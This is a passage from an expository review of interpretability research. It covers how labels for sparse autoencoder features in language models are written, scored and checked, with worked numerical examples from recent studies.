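2. Show them to GPT-4.1 mini and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. For a watermelon feature, one of these might describe a watermelon-eating contest.
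3. Run the new texts through the model and count how many activate the feature.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but some with high interpretability scores did not. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth.

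The new texts might have been bad imitations, so the team asked human judges to compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the imitations were good, at least to human judges.

Poor sensitivity may be more common than these figures show, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These rules removed 79% of features in SAEs of this size. One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption, as when a mathematics feature doesn't fire on algebra because a separate algebra feature fires instead.

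Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, asked whether a feature that fires on a text still fires when someone rewords it. They trained GPT-2 SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input. They focused on rare features, defined as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. Feature 5549, the nutrition feature on Neuronpedia, would count as rare by that definition.

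| Features kept, k | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a crowded cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

A larger k lets more features fire at once, but it does not necessarily make them more reliable, because the extra places go to features with low scores, many of which are close together. The team called a cut-off crowded when the last feature kept scored less than 0.01 above the first one rejected. Rewording the text can then easily change which features fire. In one case, a rare feature with the 128th-highest score was just inside the cut-off. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it fell to 155th and stopped firing. Across all active features, those nearest the cut-off stopped firing after 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

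The team also trained SAEs with a penalty on features that dropped below the cut-off when the text changed. On texts they hadn't used to design the method, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely affected reconstruction. It did not help on Gemma-2-9B, where fewer inputs had many features near the cut-off.

The two studies differ on what makes features unreliable. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million, and that it was higher when more features could fire at once. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the number of features made a difference of only 1.9 percentage points, and letting more features fire at once made rare ones less sensitive. This may be because Tian and colleagues mostly imitated a feature's strongest examples, which would activate it far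 above any cut-off, whereas Huang and colleagues included texts on which the feature barely fired. Huang and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each text before testing it, which could make a feature that responds to a single word look less reliable than it is.

These results affect how the researcher should interpret the crop paper. If her proposed property is right and the feature's sensitivity is 0.86, the feature will still fail to activate on a single fitting text 14% of the time. Assuming that failures are independent, it will fail on two such texts in a row only about 2% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.2, however, it would fail on ten in a row about 11% of the time. Several test texts are enough to reject a property for a typical feature, but perhaps not for an insensitive one.

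### When the pattern is something missing

A unit can also fire because something is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this in image-recognition models. Such a neuron needs one thing that raises its activation and another that lowers it. In one example, a neuron that helps to recognise Border Collies responds to that breed's appearance, but features typical of Leonbergers, another breed, suppress it. The images that activate it most strongly show Border Collies, and nothing in them reveals that Leonberger features lower its activation.

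To measure the effect, the team took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In one model, VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch from the images that activated the neuron least. The random patches served as a control, because pasting anything into a picture might disturb the model.

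The study did not test language models, but the encoder of an SAE can do the same thing, because its learned numbers can be negative. Suppose that a feature's activation is

ReLU(s − t − 1)

where s is the strength of reported measurements in a text and t is the strength of first-person narration.

| Text | s | t | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin study | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
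| Diary of someone counting calories | 6 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Bus company's slogan | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Childhood memoir | 0 | 6 | −7 | 0 |

The top of this ranking would contain impersonal reports on any subject, and might include all three of the researcher's papers. She could work out that they all report measurements. But they also lack first-person narration, recipes, dialogue and many other things, and she couldn't tell from the list which of these absences matters.

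Hesse and colleagues recommend looking for the inputs with the lowest values before the activation function, here ReLU. The memoir would then stand out at −7, although its activation is the same as the slogan's. The researcher could also add a first-person sentence to one copy of the vitamin study and an impersonal sentence of the same length to another. If only the first-person sentence lowers the activation, she has found part of the feature's condition for firing.

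### The case for trusting the top documents

Despite these problems, it makes sense to start with the top documents, because a pattern is usually easiest to see there and the weakest activations may be partly accidental. The paraphrase results support this, since features far above the cut-off almost always survived rewording and those just above it almost never did. A label written to cover every weak activation might describe accidents of wording.

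Strong activations should also affect the model more, since an activation of 10 adds ten times as much of the feature's direction as an activation of 1. One evaluation on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives more weight to each feature's strong activations. In the invented example of 10,000 documents, weighting by activation would raise the share that fit "drug doses" from 28% to about 40%, using the midpoint of each row.

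However, this argument concerns individual activations, and there are far more weak ones than strong ones. In the same example, the 20 strongest documents contribute only about 1% of the feature's total activation, while the 8,000 weakest contribute just over half. Squaring the activations gives strong ones more weight and is a reasonable measure of how much worse the reconstruction would be without the feature, but the top 20 still account for only about 4% of the squared total. Small activations might not affect the model's later layers, which would strengthen the case for the top documents, but a researcher would have to test this by removing weak and strong activations separately and comparing the effects on the model's predictions.

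## How reliable labels written by language models are

An explainer usually produces a plausible label whether or not a feature has a pattern, so researchers need to tell good labels from bad ones. With millions of features to check, they usually give this task to a second language model, the scorer. It uses each label to make predictions, which researchers compare with the feature's real activations.

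### How a label gets its score

The oldest method of scoring labels is simulation, which Bills and colleagues used for their GPT-2 neuron labels. The scorer reads the label and a new text, then predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Document A from the first section, "The yeast cost little", had activations of 0, 7.2, 0 and 0. Given the label "baking", a scorer might predict 0, 8, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 1. Given the label "prices", it might predict 0, 0, 8 and 0, for a correlation of −0.33.

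Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to predict the feature's activation on every token, so researchers usually test each label on a small mixture of random texts and texts that activate the feature most strongly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that simulation also puts too much emphasis on how strongly a feature fires. An SAE feature is zero on nearly every text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all. They propose treating a label as a rule for sorting texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

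Their detection test, which Kim and colleagues used in DECODE, does this for whole texts. Fuzzing is a similar test for individual tokens, in which the scorer sees texts with certain tokens marked and has to pick out the correctly marked ones. In document A, the correct mark would be on "yeast", and an incorrect one might be on "cost".

The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the", but only in court judgments. The label "the word 'the'" would score well on fuzzing, because the correct mark is always on "the". It would fail at detection, because almost every English text contains the word. The label "court judgments" would score well on detection but fail at fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

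Two other tests do not need answers from a scorer. One of them, the embedding score, in effect uses the label as a search query for activating texts. It is the fastest method, and replacing its 400-million-parameter embedding model with a 7-billion-parameter one did not significantly improve the scores.

The surprisal score asks whether the label makes a text easier to predict. For a text x and a label z, it uses

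log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is a fixed dummy label and p is the probability that a language model gives the text after reading the label. If "baking" raises the log-probability of a bread recipe from −45 to −40, the difference is 5. A good label should produce larger differences on activating texts than on others. In practice, surprisal agreed least with the other scores, while fuzzing agreed most closely with simulation.

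All of these methods test when a feature fires, but some features are easier to describe by what they do. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words connected with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. For such features, they propose intervention scoring. They steer the model with the feature while it writes, then measure how much more probable the label becomes to a scorer that has read the result:

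average of log p(label | steered text) − average of log p(label | ordinary text)

The comparison is fair only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any feature look easy to interpret by forcing the model to repeat itself.

According to Paulo and colleagues, Huang and others showed in 2023 that existing scores for explanations of when a neuron fires were a poor guide to whether those explanations could predict the effect of intervening on it. A label can therefore score well and still mislead someone who wants to use the feature for steering.

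### The choice of examples

The label depends heavily on which passages the explainer reads. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens each with the active tokens highlighted, and compared several ways of choosing the passages. Using only the passages that activated the feature most strongly often gave concise, specific labels that described those passages accurately but missed much of what else activated the feature. Choosing at random from all the passages that activated the feature gave labels with wider coverage, but these sometimes described the strongest examples less well. Choosing passages from each tenth of the activation distribution, a form of the quantile sampling described in the previous section, sometimes gave labels too broad to be useful.

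Sampling documents from a wider range of activations doesn't guarantee a better label. Suppose a feature has one clear meaning at high activations and a mixture of weak, accidental ones at lower activations. An explainer given the full range may produce a label as vague as "words in context", while one given only the top documents may produce "drug doses" even though the feature mostly fires on other things. Readers can't detect either error from the label alone.

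A score can hide the second error if the test texts also come from the top of the ranking. In the earlier invented example, the label "drug doses" fitted all of the 20 strongest documents but only 28% of the 10,000 that activated the feature. Suppose that it also fits 5% of non-activating documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the activating texts that the label fits and the non-activating texts that it doesn't. If the activating test texts come from the top 20, balanced accuracy is

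(1.00 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975

If they come from the whole range, it is

(0.28 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.615

The same label for the same feature can score differently depending on where in the activation ranking the test texts came from, so a published score is hard to interpret unless researchers also report where in the ranking they drew the texts.

Short passages are another problem, because a feature that responds to the structure of a whole page may have no visible pattern in 32 tokens. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to miss such features. They considered longer passages, but these would have required either fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive explainer.

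### A good score for a rare feature

Even with well-chosen activating texts, a high score can give the wrong impression of how often the label and the feature go together. Suppose that a label fits 92% of activating texts and 24% of non-activating ones. Its balanced accuracy is

(0.92 + 0.76) / 2 = 0.84

In a test with equal numbers of texts that do and don't activate the feature, 79% of the texts that fit the label would activate it. That share would be lower in an ordinary corpus, because features rarely fire. If this one fires on 0.5% of texts, a corpus of 100,000 texts would divide up as follows.

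| | Label fits | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| Feature does not fire | 23,880 | 75,620 | 99,500 |
| Total | 24,340 | 75,660 | 100,000 |

The label's specificity, in this report's sense, is 92%, but the feature fires on only 460 of the 24,340 texts that fit the label, a sensitivity of about 1.9%. The label is still informative, since a text that fits it is nearly four times as likely as an average text to activate the feature. But if someone searched the corpus for texts that match the label, about 98% of the results would not activate the feature.

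When a feature doesn't activate on text that fits its label, the only problem may be that the label is too broad. For example, a feature that responds reliably to vitamin deficiencies might be labelled "health". The label alone doesn't explain the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured.

The problem gets worse for rarer features. Paulo and colleagues say that activating texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant texts for each feature. At 0.01%, about one in 2,600 texts that fit the same label would activate the feature, although the label's balanced accuracy would still be 0.84.

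A label for a feature that fires on 0.5% of texts would have to fit no more than about 0.46% of non-activating texts, compared with 24% in the example, for half of the texts it fits to activate the feature. Balanced accuracy would then rise from 0.84 to 0.96, and the label would go from nearly useless for finding activating texts to right half the time. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, so researchers could also report the two percentages behind it and how often the feature fires.

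### The same feature, scored twice

The calculation assumes that a researcher knows the score accurately. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this by scoring the same features repeatedly while varying the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the label one at a time. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in each experiment. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

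To measure consistency they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps the same score when the procedure changes, and near 0 if each feature's score changes by much more than the features differ from one another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The team called values under 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or higher good. Each cell in the table gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

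| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most consistent score overall, but its results depended heavily on which examples the team sampled. Fuzzing was unreliable in every row. Its scores changed substantially even when the team paraphrased a label without changing its meaning, so a high fuzzing score may partly reflect lucky wording. This is a problem for the several studies that use fuzzing as a substitute for simulation because it takes less compute.

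Averages were much steadier, with the mean detection score for Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But the scores of individual features can change a lot while the average stays stable. With most of the scores, including detection, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, which for a pool of 250 features is fewer than one shared feature on average. A team that publishes its ten best-scoring features could therefore get an almost completely different ten by sampling again.

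The labels stayed similar in meaning across conditions even when their scores changed a lot, so comparing the labels themselves would not reveal the problem.

These results also weaken many comparisons between types of SAE. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus, the choice of corpus accounted for 50% and the type of SAE for 11%. If two papers use different corpora and report slightly different scores, the difference is weak evidence of which SAE has clearer features.

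However, a low ICC can have several causes. A feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia and GitHub, so some disagreement between corpora is legitimate. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that consistency was also poor between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing. The ICC is also low when all the features have similar scores, because small changes can then reorder them. Finally, the team sampled only 320,000 tokens from each corpus (10,000 sequences of 32 tokens), compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. Rare features would have had few activating examples, so larger samples may give steadier scores.

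Repetition helps if the errors are independent. When R is the ICC for a single measurement, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over m measurements:

mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

For detection on Pythia, where R for the random draw was 0.178, a researcher would need to average about 14 draws to reach an R of 0.75. On Apertus, where R was 0.071, it would take about 40. That many draws is practical for one puzzling feature, but for a whole SAE with hundreds of thousands of features, it would remove much of the advantage of a score that takes little compute.

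### High scores for an untrained model

A score could be perfectly consistent and still be weak evidence of what a language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had randomised. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, while others had every weight randomised. They also trained SAEs on the original models as they were before any training. None of the randomised or untrained models could predict text, so concepts such as "legal language" served no purpose in them.

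For each SAE, the team labelled 100 randomly chosen features and calculated their fuzzing scores. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the team fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even when the token was repeated, and the scores were near chance. The test can therefore detect a complete absence of structure, but it can't reliably distinguish structure that came from training from structure that didn't.

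The features themselves did differ. For each feature, the team measured how its activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on 16 tokens has an entropy of 4. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which is what we would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models it tended to be lower, and it did not rise in this way, because features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

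A random network can produce features with good labels. It transforms its input arbitrarily, but it transforms the same token similarly each time, so an SAE can still find a direction for "Tuesday". The label "the word Tuesday" is then correct and its high score is justified, but the score is not evidence that the model has learned anything about Tuesdays.

Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap between the scores of trained and random models in the smallest models they tested, and Bricken and colleagues had already found that automatic scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Most of Heap and colleagues' results rest on fuzzing, which later turned out to be the least reliable score, although detection gave similar results. The retraining test that Gerasimov and colleagues used is a better guide than either score to whether a feature reflects training.

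### How labels compare with human judgment

People can check labels directly, but the results depend on what they see. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 randomly chosen features, all labelled on Neuronpedia, from an SAE with about 262,000 features trained on layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 features (77.5%), the top examples were too varied to show a coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the existing label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate for 22.

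The 22 inaccurate labels are the clearest evidence against the explainer, because a person could see the pattern it had missed. Meng and colleagues note that labels written from examples can be too broad, fail to distinguish one feature from another, or miss how the feature affects the output. Citing *FADE* (2025), by Puri and colleagues, they add that labels can also be semantically misaligned with the feature. As the subtitle of *FADE*, "Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features", suggests, a poor label may not be caused by a flaw in the SAE.

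The 77.5% estimate for noisy features may be too high, because Meng and colleagues looked only at top examples and could have missed some patterns. It is also far higher than the share that DECODE reported for a different SAE. Only 45 features had a clear pattern, so the estimate that about half of their labels were wrong has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points.

DECODE's score-based rules passed most of the noisy features instead of identifying their labels as bad. A comparison from a different task also suggests that language models accept too much. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that control personality traits such as extraversion. They steered a model with 723 candidate features and asked the language model Qwen3-235B whether each one clearly shifted the model's answers along the intended trait. Three psychologists judged the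 same candidates independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Qwen rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Qwen picked 286 features, and the psychologists rejected 64% of them, although Qwen had been instructed to be conservative. They accepted the other 103, which is much better than the 55 or so expected from random picks. Those 103 made up 75% of all the features the psychologists accepted, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that Qwen is a useful assistant. Qwen and the psychologists gave the same verdict on 70% of the candidates. Rejecting every candidate would have produced 81% agreement, because most were bad, but found no good features.

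Corrected for chance, the agreement was about 0.31, where 1 is perfect. The psychologists' agreement with one another before their discussion averaged 0.74 on a similar scale, so the task was not hopelessly subjective. The study doesn't directly measure label accuracy, because Qwen was judging the effects of steering, not describing top documents. But it does show that when a language model screens many candidates and only a minority are good, most of what it keeps can be wrong even if it recognises most of the good ones.

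### Harder tests

One remedy is to use non-activating examples more carefully. They can help the explainer, as in O'Neill and colleagues' prompt. They can also help the scorer, but only if a wrong label would fail on them, and random web pages are usually too easy for that.

Suppose the researcher's feature does respond to reports of how an outcome changes with a measured quantity. The invented percentages below compare that label with the label "scientific research". The hard negatives are scientific papers on which the feature doesn't fire.

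| | "Scientific research" | "How an outcome changes with a measured quantity" |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts that fit | 100% | 90% |
| Random web pages that fit | 5% | 4% |
| Hard negatives that fit | 95% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy with web pages | 0.975 | 0.93 |
| Balanced accuracy with hard negatives | 0.525 | 0.70 |

The wrong label scores higher when the negative examples are random web pages, because almost any scientific label separates papers from shopping sites. The better label scores higher with hard negatives, although its own score falls because the test is harder. Scores from the two tests therefore aren't comparable. The score on hard negatives also doesn't measure how often the label would fail in ordinary text, where such difficult cases are rarer.

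The researcher has to choose hard negatives that resemble the top-activating documents in some way, and the type of resemblance determines which labelling errors she can find. Papers on similar subjects would help her find a label that only names a topic, but she would need texts with similar strings of letters to find a label that missed a spelling pattern.

### Letting the explainer refuse

Another remedy is to let the explainer say that it can't see a pattern. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, did this while looking for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. Their SAE was unusual. Each input combined an embedding of a word in its context with the probabilities that the two models gave to that word, so its features describe differences between models and not the inside of either one. The labelling procedure would work equally well for ordinary SAE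 features:

1. Show Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 20 of the words that most strongly activate a feature, each in its context. Ask whether they form a coherent group, and request a description only if they do.
2. Show the description and examples again in a new prompt. Claude can keep the label, suggest a better one, reject the group as incoherent, or report two coherent groups and label each.
3. Have a person check the surviving labels. The person rewrites labels that are slightly wrong and discards features that no label fits.

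The option to report two groups is useful because it distinguishes the second and third interpretations of the researcher's list. The resulting labels could be very specific, such as one for the word "were" in hypothetical statements, usually after "if you".

Tjuatja and Neubig don't report how much the option to refuse improved their labels, and they still found inaccurate labels and incoherent groups when they checked by hand. Of the 200 features that Meng and colleagues inspected, 155 had no visible pattern. If the explainer had refused to label exactly those 155, and its other labels had stayed the same, the share of its labels that were accurate would have risen from 11.5% to 51%. A real explainer would also refuse to label some features whose pattern it had missed, and a researcher who discarded those features would lose the ones that Cammarata thinks are most often misread.

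### Labels from the feature's direction

The most radical remedy is to write the label without reading any top documents. Meng and colleagues trained language models to describe a feature directly from its direction in the decoder. They call such a model a verbalizer. It receives the same short prompt for every feature, which ends by asking for the target concept. At one layer, the team adds the feature's direction to the vectors for the last four tokens of the prompt:

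h′ = h + αnv

Here h is the original vector, v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and n is the average length of the original vectors. α, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the addition. The later layers then have to turn the altered vectors into a phrase.

An ordinary model does this badly, so the team trained the later layers on up to 48,000 features already labelled on Neuronpedia. Many of those labels were poor, so they first had another language model remove features with inconsistent examples or vague labels. They then tested the verbalizer on features it had not seen.

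With Gemma 3 27B, the best version agreed with the existing labels for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. Before training, the same model agreed for only 1–3%. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 features. Results were much worse for smaller models and later layers. In layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, agreement was at most 52%.

Meng and colleagues stress that these percentages measure agreement with the original labels, not accuracy. The model that judged agreement was lenient and accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the original, or strongly associated with it. The original labels were based on top examples, so a verbalizer may learn to reproduce the mistakes in them. The test sets also contained only features with coherent examples and good labels, which excludes the kind of feature the researcher is trying to understand.

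In some cases, the verbalizer was more precise than the original label. One feature was labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but it always fired most strongly on "forever", and the verbalizer produced "forever". For another feature, it produced "gu- prefix". That feature fires at the start of unrelated words, including "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume", so its top documents could be about soft drinks, fashion and French history. Neuronpedia's label also identified the letters, but the verbalizer did so without any of the words in its input.

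The researcher could therefore use a verbalizer to get a second label that doesn't depend on which three documents came top. But if her feature has several meanings, the verbalizer may blend them into one phrase. When the team added two directions at once, one for river names and one for overflowing, it produced "river overflow". For love and coffee, it produced "love of coffee". A feature whose direction lay halfway between drug doses and water in pipes might get a similar label, such as "dosing of fluids", which would sound like a shared property even though the feature had two separate meanings.

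## What can and cannot be concluded from a label

Suppose a feature is labelled "deception" and the label predicts well where the feature fires. An auditor sees the feature fire while a language model answers a question, and concludes that the model is lying. The label alone does not support her conclusion, because "deception" could stand for at least four different claims.

| Claim | What would support it |
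|---|---|
| When the feature fires, the text involves deception | Ratings of texts that activate the feature, both strongly and weakly |
| When a text involves deception, the feature fires | A set of deceptive texts that someone collected without using the feature |
| The model represents deception at that point | Texts that share the same words but differ in whether anyone deceives, and signs that the model uses the feature |
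| The feature causes deceptive behaviour | Changes in the model's output when someone removes or adds the feature |

A model that never lies still needs to represent deception to follow a detective novel, so the auditor's conclusion goes further than most of those in the table.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the first and last kinds of claim separately in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using the ratings and steering described earlier. The steering was a new test of the labels, because the team wrote the labels from texts where the features fired and then steered the model on texts where they didn't.

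*Scaling Monosemanticity* found it harder to show that a feature fires on everything its label covers than to show that it fires only on those things, partly because it is difficult to generate test texts without bias. Even for the carefully tested code-error feature, the paper does not claim that it covers every kind of error, and says that many other features probably cover different kinds.

### Features that are silent where the label fits

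One reason a feature may not fire on text that fits its label is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In the standard example, a feature seems to fire on every word that begins with a certain letter but misses a few of them, because narrower features for those words fire instead.

The training loss rewards this. As a simplified example, let u and v be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where u represents "begins with s" and v represents everything else about the word "short". The vector for "short" is u + v. An SAE could rebuild it in two ways.

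| | Letter feature | Feature for "short" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | Direction u, fires at 1 | Direction v, fires at 1 | 2 |
| With absorption | Direction u, silent | Direction (u + v)/√2, fires at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are exact, but absorption has the lower sparsity penalty. It also uses one active feature instead of two, so a limit on the number of active features in an SAE would favour it too. Subtracting v from the letter feature's encoder row makes the feature inactive on "short", where it gives 1 − 1 = 0. The feature still fires at 1 on "snake", which contains u but not v.

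The exceptions don't activate the letter feature, so they never appear in its ranking. The vector for "short" still contains u, so an inactive feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept at that point.

Chanin and other colleagues later found that absorption gets worse as SAEs grow, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding that features in larger SAEs are less sensitive on average. Larger SAEs have room for more narrow features that could absorb a broad one. In Templeton and colleagues' experiments, for example, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to eleven more specific features in the largest.

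The largest SAE also has a feature for scam emails. If a feature like that fired in place of a general "deception" feature, an auditor who checked only the general one would miss the scams.

### Whether the model represents the concept

A feature could fire on deceptive texts only because they contain words such as "lied" and "secretly". A researcher could test this by putting the sentence "The shop is closed" into two stories, one in which the speaker knows the shop is open and one in which it is closed. If the feature fires on the sentence only when it is a lie, the words of the sentence can't explain the difference. She would need several pairs of stories, because the stories in each pair must differ somewhere and the feature might respond to that difference rather than to the lie.

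Templeton and colleagues found a feature that passes a test of this kind for addition. It fires on the function name "bar" when the code defines bar as adding numbers, but not when the code defines it as multiplying them. It also fires when bar merely calls another function that adds. When the model worked out the result of code that used an addition function, this feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Raising the feature's activation on code without addition made the model respond as if the code added numbers.

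Most labels have much less evidence behind them. A high label score doesn't make up for this, since Heap and colleagues also found high scores in randomised models. The absence of a feature is also hard to interpret. An SAE might have no feature for New York City, but Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify it.

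### Describing a feature by what it does

Labels written from top documents describe when a feature fires, but not how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) adds this information by multiplying a feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a score for every possible next token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature promotes most, and they supplement the description that a language model writes.

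Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features from the weights alone, without any texts or explainer. They use both halves of the SAE:

output scores = W_U d

input scores = W_E e

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, rescaled as the model rescales its final vector, and e is the feature's encoder row. W_U is the unembedding, and W_E holds the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A high output score means the feature makes a token more likely to come next. A high input score means the token tends to make the feature fire. One feature of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold" among its top output tokens, and another has "your" in several languages.

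Most features don't give such a clear list. Liu and Deng counted a list as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over the layers, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B had coherent output lists.

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, which the team set at the median of one layer. For Gemma-2-9B, looser cut-offs at the 25th percentile would raise the figure to about 50%, and stricter ones at the 75th would lower it to 10%. The spelling requirement can also exclude some meaningful features. A feature that promoted "dose", "pressure" and "rate" might fail because the words are spelled so differently.

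To check that the lists reflect real effects, Liu and Deng removed features from the model on the texts that activated them most strongly. Removing a feature with a coherent list changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer tested. A score change of 1 changes the token's odds against any unaffected token by a factor of about 2.7. Removing a comparison feature of similar size, which fired at the same place but had no coherent list, changed the same token's score by only 0.02 to 0.13.

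That comparison favours the first feature a little, because nobody would expect the second feature to affect the first one's top token. But the coherent features also had a much larger effect on the model's overall predictions. Because the experiment removed each feature at a strength it reaches in real text, it is better evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour than steering at several times the maximum.

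Input and output descriptions of the same feature can differ a lot. In Gemma-2-9B, a feature's encoder row and decoder direction have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the model uses the same token vectors at both ends, so a feature's input and output token lists should often be alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity is much lower. Many features in its earliest layers have a coherent input list but almost none have a coherent output list, and in its last layers the pattern reverses. Around layer 11, fewer than 1% of features have a coherent list of either kind. These figures show that a good description of what activates a feature can leave out most of what the feature does. However, they compare two ways of reading the weights, so they don't measure how often either list agrees with labels written from top documents.

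Some features have effects that no list of tokens would show. Liu and Deng found many whose directions strongly influence where the next layer's attention heads attend. By their main criterion, about 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B do this for at least one head. Removing such a feature changed the attention pattern more than removing a comparison feature did in at least 93% of pairs.

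### Steering with labels from human tags

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether researchers can make a model write about a chosen concept. SAE features did badly on it, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better. The features could have caused the poor result, but so could the labels that defined success.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with words such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched the tags:

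1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a feature fires. Predict that the post has a given tag if this share is above a threshold.
2. Compare the predictions with the real tags, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common each tag is. Try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the best.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and drop features that a separate score suggests will have little effect on the output.
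4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag for each forum.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B with each feature while it followed 20 instructions. GPT-4o rated every answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction, and including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. When asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model steered with the "China" feature recommended sights in Beijing. This answer is good evidence for the label, but its overall rating was zero despite full marks for the concept.

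Steering with the new labels came close to prompting on the concept rating, while steering randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels had done much worse. On the overall rating, steering with some forums' labels matched LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting did better than both.

Leaving out the separate score in step 3 reduced performance only modestly, so features that matched human tags well on the input side usually had the corresponding effect on the output, even when they hadn't been selected for that effect. This may not hold for an ordinary label, because the method kept only 50 pairs from an SAE with about 131,000 features. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so choosing good features accounted for part of the gain. The method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

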